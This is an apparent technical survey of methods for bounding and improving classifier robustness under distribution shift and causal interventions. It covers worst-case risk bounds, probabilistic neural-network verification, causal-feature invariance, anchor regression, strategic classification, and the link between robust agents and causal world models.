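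Suppose that drivers in the new region respond to discounts like those in region A, and that all other mechanisms are the same as in region B. If the insurer has recorded every relevant variable, it can combine the two sets of tables and calculate the classifier's risk exactly. If car choice in the new region might differ from both A and B, its mechanism could be anything, as in the basic problem, and the data may only give a range for the risk. The upper end of the range is

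highest risk = the maximum of E[loss in the new environment] over all causal models that reproduce every dataset and respect the selection diagram.

To search all these models, Jalaldoust and colleagues give each variable a hidden selector, whose value determines the function that maps the variable's causes to its value. If a variable and its only cause can each be 0 or 1, there are four possible functions: always 0, always 1, copy the cause, or reverse it. They prove that searching over the probabilities of the selectors' values gives the exact worst case, if the variables are discrete and the analyst knows each dataset's distribution exactly.

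The number of functions grows as fast as the number of deterministic interventions, so for larger problems the researchers represent the mechanisms with neural networks, which they train to fit the data while making the classifier's risk as high as possible. The result is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the risk only if the data are unlimited and the search finds the true maximum.

One of their simulations shows that the search can stop too low. The label is 1 if an odd number of ten binary causes equal 1, but a hidden factor flips it in 20% of cases. One input, W, records the hidden factor almost perfectly in the two existing datasets. Another input, Z, copies the label 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms for the ten causes and W may change.

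A classifier that combines the ten causes with W has error rates of 1% and 4% on the existing datasets, and the neural search estimated its worst-case error at 90%. But almost every prediction would be wrong if W came to record the reverse of the hidden factor in nearly every case. For a classifier that copies Z, the search estimated a worst-case error of about 5%, but the true figure is 10%. If W is reversed and the number of causes equal to 1 is nearly always even, W almost always differs from the label, so the classifier is wrong whenever Z copies W.

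These errors are a reason for caution about a second test, which used pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label was whether the digit was at least five, and colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one dataset and 80% in the other. The worst-case error found by the search, if the mechanism for colour changes, was about 95% for an ordinary classifier and 25% for one that saw only grey pictures. The ordinary classifier clearly relies on colour, but neither number is a guarantee.

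### Neural networks with known input probabilities

Some programs can prove bounds for an ordinary neural network if the distribution of its inputs is known. The program in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) divides the possible inputs into boxes, such as "drivers with no more than one past accident and 5 to 10 years of experience". For each box, it calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's output.

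Take a score equal to twice the number of accidents minus the years of experience. In this box it lies between −10 and −3, so the program can prove that every driver in the box is below a cut-off of 0. If the range for a box includes the cut-off, the program splits the box and tries again. At any point,

P(boxes proved bad) ≤ P(bad event) ≤ 1 − P(boxes proved safe).

A Bayesian network can provide the probability of each box. To bound errors, the analyst can include the true label in that network as an additional input that the classifier ignores. The network's arrows do not have to represent causal relationships, because the result is about one fixed distribution.

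In a test on a neural network that helps crewless aircraft avoid collisions, the program took ten seconds to show that between 0.17% and 2.92% of inputs violate a safety rule. After an hour, the range had narrowed to between 1.12% and 1.75%. These figures are for a uniform distribution over the network's five input variables. An earlier program needed almost nine hours to find the exact figure, 1.43%.

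Boetius and colleagues also used a Bayesian network fitted to US census data to check whether neural networks that predict income treat men and women alike. Their program finished within 30 minutes for up to seven inputs, but took more than an hour for eight, which have 2.4 billion combinations of values. With four inputs, checking a network with 10,000 neurons took little longer than checking a small one. The method can therefore handle much larger networks than the circuit method has, but not many more inputs. The bounds are proven except for possible rounding errors, which the program does not control.

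Newer verifiers split the problem differently. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the values that enter individual neurons instead of on the network's inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and uses them to decide where to split.

All three programs take the input distribution as given, so none of them searches for the worst intervention. If the analyst has a causal model and only a few deterministic interventions are possible, such as the 64 in the insurance example, the analyst could run a verifier on each one. The largest upper bound would be a guaranteed bound on IntRob. This is infeasible for the 10^36 interventions in the larger insurance test.

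### Limits on distance

Instead of naming mechanisms, an analyst can assume that the new distribution lies within some distance of the original one. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution of inputs into the other. Their certificate is

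risk after the shift ≤ original risk + ρ × L,

where ρ is the largest distance allowed and L limits how fast the loss can change as the inputs move. For example, if the original risk is 0.05, ρ is 0.03 and L is 2, the risk cannot exceed 0.11. The loss has to change gradually, so it cannot simply be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. But the analyst can use hinge loss, which also penalises predictions that are only just right. It is never smaller than the error count, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate.

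Gokavarapu and colleagues state the certificate for shifts that leave the probability of each label given the inputs unchanged, but this condition is not enough. Suppose a classifier predicts "no accident" for everyone, and drivers have accidents exactly when their annual mileage exceeds a certain threshold. The prediction never changes, so L is 0 and the formula allows no increase in risk. Yet if everyone starts just below the threshold and then moves just above it, the error rate rises from 0 to 1. The proof fails here because it assumes that the label has the same distribution at the original and shifted inputs. The certificate does hold if each case keeps its label when its inputs move, as in the paper's worked example.

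A limit on how far the inputs move also doesn't restrict changes in the label's mechanism. Gokavarapu and colleagues show that if every label changes from 0 to 1, the risk of a classifier that always predicts 0 rises from 0 to 1, however small the distance between the input distributions. In a more realistic example from the insurer's case study, worse cushioning in cars makes false negatives more common without changing any of the classifier's inputs, so the distance is 0.

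Measuring the distance over all the variables would include such changes, but limiting that distance would still differ from considering only plausible interventions. One such distance is the smallest share of drivers whose facts must change to turn one distribution into the other. A discount that raises the share of risk-seeking drivers taking the class from 20% to 60% affects 30% × 40% = 12% of all drivers, and the probability of the bad event rises from 0.019 to 0.050. But a distance of 0.12 also allows a distribution in which another 12% of drivers have accidents in the low-premium group. This raises the probability to 0.139, although no discount would have that effect.

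The same set leaves out some plausible interventions. If the government made the driving class compulsory, 38% of drivers would have to change, far above the 12% limit. The bad event would then have probability 0.083, below the 0.139 that the set allows. An insurer with a threshold of 0.1 would reject its rule because of the distance limit, even though the rule would pass under both of these policies.

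| Limit on the change | Highest probability of the bad event |
|---|---|
| At most 60% of risk-seeking drivers take the class, all else unchanged | 0.050 |
| Any change to who takes the class, all else unchanged | 0.083 |
| Any change to at most 12% of drivers | 0.139 |

Distance limits are useful when nobody knows which mechanisms will change. They can also allow for the difference between a sample and the population it came from, but with many inputs, keeping the distance small requires a very large sample. *Concave Certificates* (2026), which gives distance-based certificates for deep networks, notes that the distance needed shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n) for N cases and n dimensions. With 17 dimensions, halving the distance takes about 131,000 times as many cases.

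*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) combines the two kinds of limit by putting a distance limit on the unexplained influences in a causal model and specifying a set of interventions. The method is meant to translate a detailed causal model into a simpler one, not to assess a classifier. It takes the worst case over the unexplained influences but only the average over the interventions, so it would need changes before it could bound a classifier's worst case under intervention.

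The table compares the methods with the circuit bounds.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Changes covered | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit bounds | The full causal graph and the tables of all unchanged mechanisms | Any change to the chosen mechanisms | Proof |
| Subbaswamy and colleagues | Records of W, Z and the loss, with Z covering the common causes | Changes to W given Z, limited by the size of the subsample | Statistical estimate with a confidence interval |
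| Thams and colleagues | Records of the loss, the changing variables and their causes | Shifts up to a chosen size in one or more mechanisms | Approximation, estimated from data |
| Jalaldoust and colleagues, exact version | A selection diagram and the exact distribution of each dataset | Any change to the marked mechanisms that fits the data | Proof |
| Jalaldoust and colleagues, neural version | A selection diagram and samples from each environment | The same | Approximation that can be too low |
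| Boetius and colleagues | The neural network and the distribution of its inputs | None | Proof, apart from rounding errors |
| Gokavarapu and colleagues | The original risk, a distance limit and a limit on how fast the loss changes | Any movement of inputs within the distance, if each case keeps its label | Proof |

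## Classifiers that rely on causal features

The methods so far assess existing classifiers. Developers can also build in some robustness by giving a classifier only causal features, the inputs that are direct causes of the label. If interventions don't change how these causes produce the label, the probability of each label given all its direct causes stays the same, whatever else in the environment changes.

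### How far accuracy can still fall

Suppose the label has two classes and one direct cause, which divides cases into two groups. A classifier predicts the more common label in each group. It is right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second. If 80% of cases belong to the first group, its accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

An intervention on the cause can change the proportions of the groups but not the label probabilities within each group. In the worst case, only the second group remains and the accuracy falls to 0.6. With two classes, the more common label in a group always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a classifier that predicts this label always has an accuracy of at least 0.5. With ten classes, the same argument guarantees an accuracy of only 0.1.

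Now suppose the classifier is also given an effect of the label, such as a symptom of a disease, which agrees with the label 95% of the time in both groups and for both labels. Copying the effect gives an accuracy of 0.95. No rule does better on the original data, even one that also uses the cause, because the effect is more reliable than the cause in both groups. Ordinary training would therefore tend to produce a classifier that copies the effect. But an intervention on the effect's mechanism can make the effect always disagree with the label, and the accuracy of this classifier then falls to 0. The classifier that uses only the cause starts 11 percentage points lower but cannot fall below 0.6.

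### Why no other predictor has a better worst case

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that this kind of caution is the best protection against the worst case. Their theorem is about regression, where the label is a number and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. They assume that some set S of inputs has the same relation to the label everywhere:

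P(Y | X_S) is the same in every training environment and in the new one.

Their predictor gives the average label for each combination of values of S. Apart from a technical condition on densities, the theorem states that this predictor minimises

the maximum of E[(Y − f(X))²] over all environments that keep P(Y | X_S) the same.

If there are no hidden common causes and no intervention changes the label's mechanism, the set of all the label's direct causes qualifies as S.

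No other predictor has a lower worst-case loss than the one that uses only S. For any environment in the set, we can build a second one in which S and the label have the same joint distribution but all other inputs are pure noise. The predictor based on S has the same loss in both environments, and no other predictor can beat it in the second, because the other inputs contain no information about the label. Any other predictor's worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of the predictor based on S in any environment, including its worst one.

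In the simplest version of the theorem, the label is a linear function of S plus noise that has the same distribution in every environment. The squared error then always equals the noise variance, so it does not rise when the environment changes. In the two-group example, accuracy can fall because labels are harder to predict in one group than in the other.

The argument also works for classification, with the error rate as the loss, if the classifier predicts the most probable class for each combination of values of S. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) contains a similar proof for general loss functions, showing that a classifier that is optimal at every value of the causal factors stays optimal in a new environment if all the values that appear there were also in the training data. For other values, the developer has to assume that the learned rule extrapolates correctly.

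If the direct causes barely predict the label, the lowest achievable worst-case loss may be close to that of guessing, so the theorem does not guarantee a low loss.

### When the label's relation to its causes changes

The guarantee holds only if the classifier sees all the direct causes, and often it sees only some of them. In the insurance example, the driver's attitude to risk affects accidents, but the classifier doesn't see it. Among drivers with a luxury car who have taken the class, 4.1% have an accident under the original tables. If everyone takes the class, the figure rises to 11.1%. The mechanism for accidents is unchanged, and car and class are both causes of accidents. The figure rises because attitude to risk also influences who takes the class, and the new policy brings risk-seeking drivers into this group.

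Attitude to risk is a hidden common cause of the class and the accident. A hidden cause that doesn't influence the inputs can still reduce the classifier's accuracy, as worse cushioning did in the insurer's case study.

An unlimited intervention on the label's mechanism removes the guarantee, as it did for the two coins. If the analyst can limit the change, a weaker guarantee remains. For example, if the classifier's chance of being right can fall by at most 0.05 in each group, the lowest accuracy in the two-group example is 0.55 instead of 0.6.

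Developers can test whether a relation is stable across the training environments, but no training data can show that it will hold in a new environment, so developers have to assume it will. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this assumption strong, but believe that nothing useful can be proved about an unseen environment without one like it.

### When to keep an effect of the label

The proof of the minimax theorem relies on an environment in which every input outside S is noise. If interventions cannot turn all those inputs into noise, using only causes can be needlessly cautious. In the two-group example, suppose the mix of groups stays at 80/20 and only the effect's mechanism may change. A third classifier relies on the cause in the first group and copies the effect in the second. The table gives each classifier's accuracy at different levels of agreement between effect and label.

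| Classifier | 95% agreement (original) | 70% agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cause | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Copies the effect | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Cause in the first group, effect in the second | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The mixed classifier has the highest worst-case accuracy if agreement can fall to 70% but no lower. Copying the effect everywhere is best if agreement is sure to stay above 90%, and using only the cause is best if agreement may fall below 60%.

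Some of the label's effects may not change. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in populations with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one symptom appears. If the other symptom appears the same way in both populations, a classifier can safely use it alongside the causes. When there are no hidden common causes and the label's mechanism is fixed, the largest safe set of inputs leaves out only the label's effects whose mechanisms change and anything downstream of those effects.

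Rojas-Carulla and colleagues look for a stable set without knowing the causal graph by testing every subset of inputs. They keep the subsets whose prediction errors have the same distribution in all training environments, and choose the one that predicts best. An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, keeps only the inputs that all stable subsets share. This is safer for identifying causes but can be useless for prediction. If the training environments are identical, every subset is stable, so the earlier method keeps no inputs and the newer method keeps all of them. Neither result is reassuring, because identical environments give no information about which relations could change.

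A few labelled cases from the new environment can help to choose between candidate sets. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that a careful procedure can find the best of k candidates from n such cases if its loss is lower than the others' by at least about

log(k) / n.

This also requires plenty of data from the old environment and a limited shift in the inputs. If the gap is much smaller, no procedure can reliably take advantage of the better candidate. Large shifts tend to create large gaps, so causal knowledge saves the most data when the environment has changed a lot. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may require a gap of order 1/√n, which is much larger when n is large.

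### Interventions of limited strength

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, turned this trade-off into a dial. It requires data on an anchor, a variable outside the system that pushes the other variables around. The method splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor explains and a remainder, and minimises

E[(remainder)²] + γ × E[(part explained by the anchor)²].

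With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A higher γ protects against larger shifts in the directions in which the anchor already shifts the data. With γ = 4, for example, the predictor minimizes the worst-case error over shifts up to twice as large as those in the training data. As γ approaches infinity, the method looks for a predictor whose errors are uncorrelated with the anchor. The shifts may act on the label as well as on the inputs, which the guarantee for causal features does not allow. But the analyst has to assume a linear model and additive shifts.

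A later method, DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), replaces the anchor with data from several environments. It penalises a predictor for doing worse in environments with interventions than in one without. Its guarantee also assumes a linear model.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, need only two environments, neither of which has to be undisturbed, and no causal model. They consider every new environment whose averages of squares and products of the variables stay within a limit. The limit is the average of the two training environments plus γ/2 times a matrix that measures how they differ. For a linear predictor, the highest expected squared error over this set is exactly

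½ × (sum of its errors in the two environments) + ½γ × (penalty for the difference between them).

A case with one input shows what the penalty does. Suppose each unit of X adds 1 to Y, and a hidden common cause makes them rise together. In the first environment, X has variance 1 and its covariance with Y is 3, so the best-fitting slope is 3. In the second, an experimenter adds independent variation to X, which raises the variance to 3 and the covariance to 5. The best slope there is about 1.67, and the best slope for the pooled data is 2. Dividing the difference in covariance by the difference in variance gives (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, the true effect. The method chooses

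slope = (8 + 2γ) / (4 + 2γ),

which is 2 when γ = 0, 1.5 when γ = 2, and approaches 1 as γ grows.

The slope approaches the causal effect here because the experimenter's variation is independent of the hidden cause. In other cases the slope may approach a value that isn't the causal effect, but the worst-case formula still holds. The set includes only the kinds of differences already present between the two environments. If the environments differ only in the drivers' ages, the method offers little protection against a change in the drivers' cars.

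In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) try to find the causal predictor using data from a single environment. They assume that the label is a function of its causes plus noise that is independent of that function's value. The causal predictor then has the same average squared error whether its prediction is high or low. Many other predictors do not, so the method penalizes predictors whose average squared error varies with the prediction.

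They test this on simulated data in which the label has one cause and one effect. Least squares uses both, and its squared error rises from 2.86 under the original conditions to between 8.93 and 13.86 after three changes to the effect's mechanism. With a heavy penalty, their method nearly ignores the effect, and its error is about 4.0 in all four cases.

However, Yang and colleagues' worst-case theorem covers only changes in how common different predictions are, with the label's probability given all the inputs held fixed, so it does not cover a reversal of the effect. Protection against a reversal depends on finding the causal predictor, which requires a further condition that data from one environment cannot test. If all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the least-squares predictor already has constant errors, so the method returns that predictor. Yang and colleagues used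 noise with two peaks in their simulation to avoid this problem.

All these methods limit expected squared error, which also limits how often a classifier can be wrong. If the label is 0 or 1 and the classifier predicts 1 whenever a score is above 0.5, each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25. The probability of error is therefore at most four times the expected squared error. For example, a worst-case expected squared error of 0.05 guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.8, but the bound gives no guarantee once that error reaches 0.25.

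### People who change their features

Sometimes the people a classifier assesses cause the shift themselves. Miller and colleagues, who described the software company that rewards open-source contributions, show that designing a rule that encourages real improvement instead of gaming is at least as hard as discovering causes. In their example, to be sure that its rule made applicants better engineers, the company would have to know that contributing to projects improves skill, and past records alone may not establish that.

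The company could find out by experiment. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* gives efficient algorithms for a decision-maker who tries a sequence of rules and observes how people respond to each. Every new rule acts as an intervention on the features it rewards. The algorithms assume a linear relationship, and the decision-maker bears the consequences of the rules it tries during the experiment.

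In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ask when a classifier that uses only causal features stays accurate after people respond to it. In their example, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment. Education only predicts repayment, because socio-economic status, which the bank cannot see, affects both. An applicant will spend up to a budget δ on changing features if this turns a rejection into an approval.

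Their first theorem states that some classifier using only causal features makes no errors at all once δ is large enough. It needs four assumptions:

- The causal features and the hidden cause fully determine the outcome.
- Changing the causal features in certain directions never makes the outcome worse, and these directions are the same for everyone.
- Anyone whose outcome depends on the hidden cause can reach, by a limited change, a point where the outcome is good regardless of that cause.
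- The cost of a change is the distance moved.

(They also need a continuity condition.)

For example, suppose applicants of high status repay if they earn at least 30,000 a year and the rest repay if they earn at least 50,000. Between those incomes, the bank cannot tell who will repay, so it sets the requirement at 50,000. If every applicant is willing to raise their income by at least 20,000, everyone who earns between 30,000 and 50,000 meets the requirement, gets the loan and repays it. Anyone who still falls short earns less than 30,000 and would have defaulted. Every decision is correct, and would remain so if applicants were willing to raise their income further. If they would raise it by only 10,000, the bank would wrongly reject high-status applicants who earn between 30,000 and 40,000.

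A bank that rewarded education would lead some applicants to get certificates that don't improve their ability to repay. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best classifier gave less weight to the non-causal feature as the budget grew, and eventually gave it none.

The third assumption matters most. Few people can raise their income by 20,000 to satisfy a bank, and no one can change features such as age.

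Their second theorem allows the outcome to be partly random. The loss is now cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For the best classifier based on causal features, the loss after people respond is at most

H(U) + H(Y | X),

where H(U) is the uncertainty about the hidden cause and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the features are known. For a classifier that also uses non-causal features, the loss has no upper limit.

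This bound can be weak. If the hidden cause is as unpredictable as a fair coin, H(U) alone is about 0.69. A classifier that ignores every feature and gives each applicant a probability of one half also has a loss of 0.69, in any environment. So the theorem is informative only if the hidden cause is fairly predictable. It also assumes a causal graph with no arrow from the hidden cause to the causal features. In the loan example, this means socio-economic status has no effect on income, which is hard to believe. This problem affects the first theorem less, because its argument applies to each applicant separately, whatever their status.

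Accurate decisions may still leave applicants worse off. Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, applicants lose in the short term when the bank starts to anticipate their behaviour, since it then approves fewer of them. Over a longer period they may gain, because an applicant who games the rule and defaults can lose a home. For applicants to gain on average, the cost of a default must exceed

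(extra effort + value of a loan × share who lose a loan) / (share of defaults avoided).

Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant. A stricter rule requires extra effort worth 0.05 on average, leads 20% of applicants to improve instead of gaming, and denies loans to another 10% who would have defaulted. Applicants benefit on average if a default costs them more than (0.05 + 0.1)/0.3 = 0.5, or half of what the loan is worth.

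### Tests of causal features

In the largest test, models that used all features did better than models that used only causal ones. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, so they could train a model in one domain and test it in another. For each task, they hand-picked the features that influence the label and compared models that use only these with models that use every feature.

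Nastl and Hardt found that models using all features were more accurate than models using only causal features in all 16 tasks, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models' accuracy dropped at least as much when the domain changed. Special methods for learning stable predictors did no better than ordinary training on the causal features. Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the hand-picked ones. The results held when they allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

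*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the test did not meet the theory's assumptions. In these datasets, the relation between the label and several supposedly causal features changes between domains, while some non-causal features are stable. The paper concludes that the results do not settle whether causal predictors generalise better when the assumptions hold. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is little help to a developer, who would have to choose features in roughly the way that Nastl and Hardt did.

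Tests in which researchers deliberately break a correlation give the opposite result. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates data in which shape determines the label and colour agrees with the label in up to 98% of training cases, then reverses the relation between colour and label in the test data. At 98% agreement, a classifier that uses both features is about 99% accurate in training and 14% accurate on the test. A classifier that uses only shape stays near 85% in both.

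*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* reports a similar failure even when the training data include some interventions. The inputs are points in a picture of a windmill. A variable A determines which blade a point lies on, and B determines its distance from the centre. Normally B equals A, but under intervention a coin toss sets B. The researchers trained a neural network on 40,000 points, 400 of them from interventions. It identified A with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary points but 58.56% on points from interventions, slightly below the 60% achieved by always guessing the more common value of A.

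The network had learned to predict A from the distance, which is simpler to detect than the curved edges of the blades. Giving the 400 points as much weight as all the others raised accuracy under intervention to 68.65% but lowered accuracy on ordinary points to 93.24%.

Restricting this network to causal features would not help, because there are none. The position of a point is an effect of A, just as a medical image is often an effect of the disease. A robust classifier has to use the blade, whose relation to A does not change, and ignore the distance. The paper's method therefore trains the network so that its internal representations of A and B are statistically independent on the data from interventions.

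Yang and colleagues test models on real interventions, using data from human cells in which biologists had suppressed single genes. The task is to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others. The training data contain 11,485 undisturbed cells and 1,865 cells from ten interventions. The test data come from 50 interventions on other genes. The table gives each model's average squared error on its worst test intervention, after training on a sample of about 5,000 cells.

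| Interventions in the training data | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Constant-error penalty | DRIG with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

The penalty cuts the worst error by a third when there are no interventions to learn from, and adding interventions hardly improves it further. DRIG needs several interventions. Its worst error is higher than the penalty's with three interventions but lower with five, at 0.705 against 0.731.

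Two features of the design favour the robust methods. Yang and colleagues picked the 50 test interventions because least squares, fitted to undisturbed cells, did worst on them. They also chose the strength of each method using its results on the test data, which a developer could not do in practice. When the training data included no interventions, the best strength was always the highest one they tried, and they have no rule for choosing it from undisturbed data. The experiment shows that robust predictors exist for these cells, but it does not show that a developer would find them without the test results.

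### How the theorem and the tests can both hold

The minimax theorem compares predictors by their worst case over a huge set of environments, while Nastl and Hardt compared them in a few real ones. Suppose that in a new domain the effect in the two-group example agrees with the label 90% of the time instead of 95%, and the mix of groups moves from 80/20 to 60/40. The classifier that copies the effect falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The one that uses only the cause falls from 0.84 to

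0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78.

The causal classifier is less accurate in both domains and loses more accuracy between them, 6 percentage points compared with 5. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern, and every condition of the theorem holds here. The causal classifier would be more accurate only if the effect became much less reliable.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for average performance. They consider an effect equal to γ times the label, plus noise, where γ varies between environments. If γ averages zero, the causal predictor does at least as well on average as a predictor that uses all the features. If γ tends to have the same sign across environments, their proof requires it to vary by more than a certain amount. When it varies little, the effect helps predict the label, so discarding it can reduce accuracy.

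The theorem's conditions can also fail, as the reply to Nastl and Hardt suggests they did. Datasets about people rarely record every direct cause of an outcome such as employment. When some causes are missing, the relation between the recorded causes and the label can change, as it did for car and driving class in the insurance example. A model restricted to the recorded causes then loses information without becoming more stable.

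Tests disagree in large part because researchers choose the environments differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) treats a benchmark as valid only if ordinary training fails on it. This makes sense for comparing remedies, but such benchmarks cannot show how often a remedy is needed. The failures do occur outside the laboratory, and the same paper cites chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of the scanner and failed at new hospitals.

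Nastl and Hardt's advice for generalising to new domains is to train the best possible model on all the available features. This seems sound if the shift to the new domain resembles differences already present in the data. It is riskier if people can profit from changing a feature, because nobody in the 16 datasets was responding to the models under test. A developer who has a causal model can instead compute the circuit bounds for both classifiers under the same intervention set and see which has the better guarantee.

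## What robustness implies about a decision-maker's knowledge

An analyst can use a causal model to find out how robust a classifier is. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that, conversely, a decision-maker that does well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The decision-maker is called an agent and could be a doctor, a firm or a computer program. The agent knows which intervention has taken place and can change its decisions in response. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain drug knows about the drug and adjusts the diagnoses.

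### Regret

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a decision from what it observes, and a utility function scores the outcome. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy in the environment after the intervention:

regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy.

If a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, expected utility equals accuracy. The best accuracy is at most 1, so regret never exceeds the probability of error. But regret can be low even when errors are common. If an intervention replaces the label with a fair coin toss that no input predicts, every policy is wrong half the time and has a regret of 0.

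### The theorems and their assumptions

Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that can refer only to that variable. For example, an intervention can force a coin to show heads or turn it over after it lands. It cannot make Y copy X, because that would create a loop if Y causes X, and the aim is to discover the graph without assuming it. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

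According to the first theorem, if an agent has zero regret under all mixtures of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the probability tables for every variable that affects the utility, directly or through other variables. The second theorem allows regret of up to δ, in which case the policies determine approximate tables whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The reconstructed graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

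Both theorems need several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change anything in the environment that affects the utility. This covers ordinary prediction, but not an insurer whose premiums change how people drive.
- No single policy is best for every probability distribution of the environment's variables.
- The variables include all common causes and have finitely many values. The agent need not observe them all.
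- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the list of variables and the utility function.
- The agent keeps its regret low under interventions on every variable, including the label, and also when some of its inputs are hidden.

The theorems hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions occur only when an environment's parameters are finely tuned, for example so that one variable changes the spread of another without changing any expected utility.

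A third theorem gives the converse, that anyone with the causal model can work out the best policy after any soft intervention, for any utility function that depends on these variables. Small errors in the model cause proportionally small regret. Together, the theorems imply that low regret across these interventions is equivalent to having an approximate causal model.

### Finding a probability from a change of decision

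The proof recovers the model from the points where the agent's prediction changes. In the two-coin example, X causes Y, and the agent must predict Y without seeing X. In a fraction q of tosses, an intervention forces X to show heads, and Y then shows heads 90% of the time. In the remaining tosses, a different intervention forces Y to show tails. The agent knows q, but not which intervention applies to a given toss.

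Y shows heads with probability 0.9q, so the best prediction is tails when q is low and heads when 0.9q is above 0.5. The switch comes at q = 5/9, or about 0.556. An observer who sees only the agent's predictions can find this point by trying different values of q, and then calculate

P(Y = heads | X forced to heads) = 0.5 / q = 0.5 / 0.556 = 0.9.

The observer repeats the procedure with X forced to tails, this time mixed with tosses in which Y is forced to heads, and finds a 10% chance of heads. Forcing X changes Y, so X must be a cause of Y. In the other two causal arrangements of the coins, the switch would not come until q = 1.

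Suppose Y causes X. To measure this effect, the observer lets the agent see X before it predicts Y. The observer forces Y to heads in a fraction q of the tosses, and forces Y to tails and X to heads in the rest. When the agent sees that X is heads, the first kind of toss has weight q × P(X = heads | Y = heads) and the second has weight 1 − q. The agent's prediction switches when the two weights are equal. Here it switches at q = 0.526, so P(X = heads | Y = heads) is 0.474 / 0.526 = 0.9.

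In larger networks, the observer starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards. At each step, the observer already knows the probability tables of the variables downstream, which leaves one unknown probability to solve for.

An agent that is allowed some regret may switch predictions too early or too late. In the first example, predicting heads is better than predicting tails by 1.8q − 1. If the allowed regret is 0.1, the agent can switch anywhere between q = 0.5 and q = 0.611, so the estimated probability lies between 0.82 and 1, which is accurate enough to show that X affects Y. If X only raised Y's chance of heads from 45% to 55%, the observer might miss the arrow from X to Y.

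### The experiment

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables and two possible decisions. They compare this to a doctor deciding whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have either of two diseases. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments can remove them, and the doctor's prescribing changes in response.

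The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions were within the regret limit. When the limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the intervention, the procedure still found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

The experiment supports the method of inferring a model from an agent's choices. It does not show that training produces such agents, because the researchers calculated each agent's decisions from the true environment. The method also had to choose between only two possible graphs.

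The theorems imply that to guarantee low regret under all these interventions, a learning algorithm must receive enough information to identify the causal graph. Records of coin tosses from one environment are not enough, because they are consistent with either causal direction between X and Y. Unlabelled data from a changed environment can help, because a shift in the distribution of X after an intervention on Y shows that Y affects X.

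### A classifier that always predicts the same class

IntRob measures the worst case for a classifier whose decision function stays fixed. Such a classifier can have a good IntRob value without encoding any causal knowledge. For example, suppose Y lands heads 95% of the time and causes X, which matches Y 90% of the time, and the classifier sees X but always predicts heads.

| Intervention | Accuracy of "always heads" | Best possible accuracy | Regret |
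|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Any local intervention on X | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A fair coin toss sets Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Y forced to tails | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If only X may change, the classifier's highest probability of error is 0.05, but it would make the same predictions regardless of which variables caused which. It does not meet the theorem's regret condition, which also requires low regret when Y changes. The second assumption implies that no decision is best for every combination of the variables' values, so such a failure exists for every constant decision.

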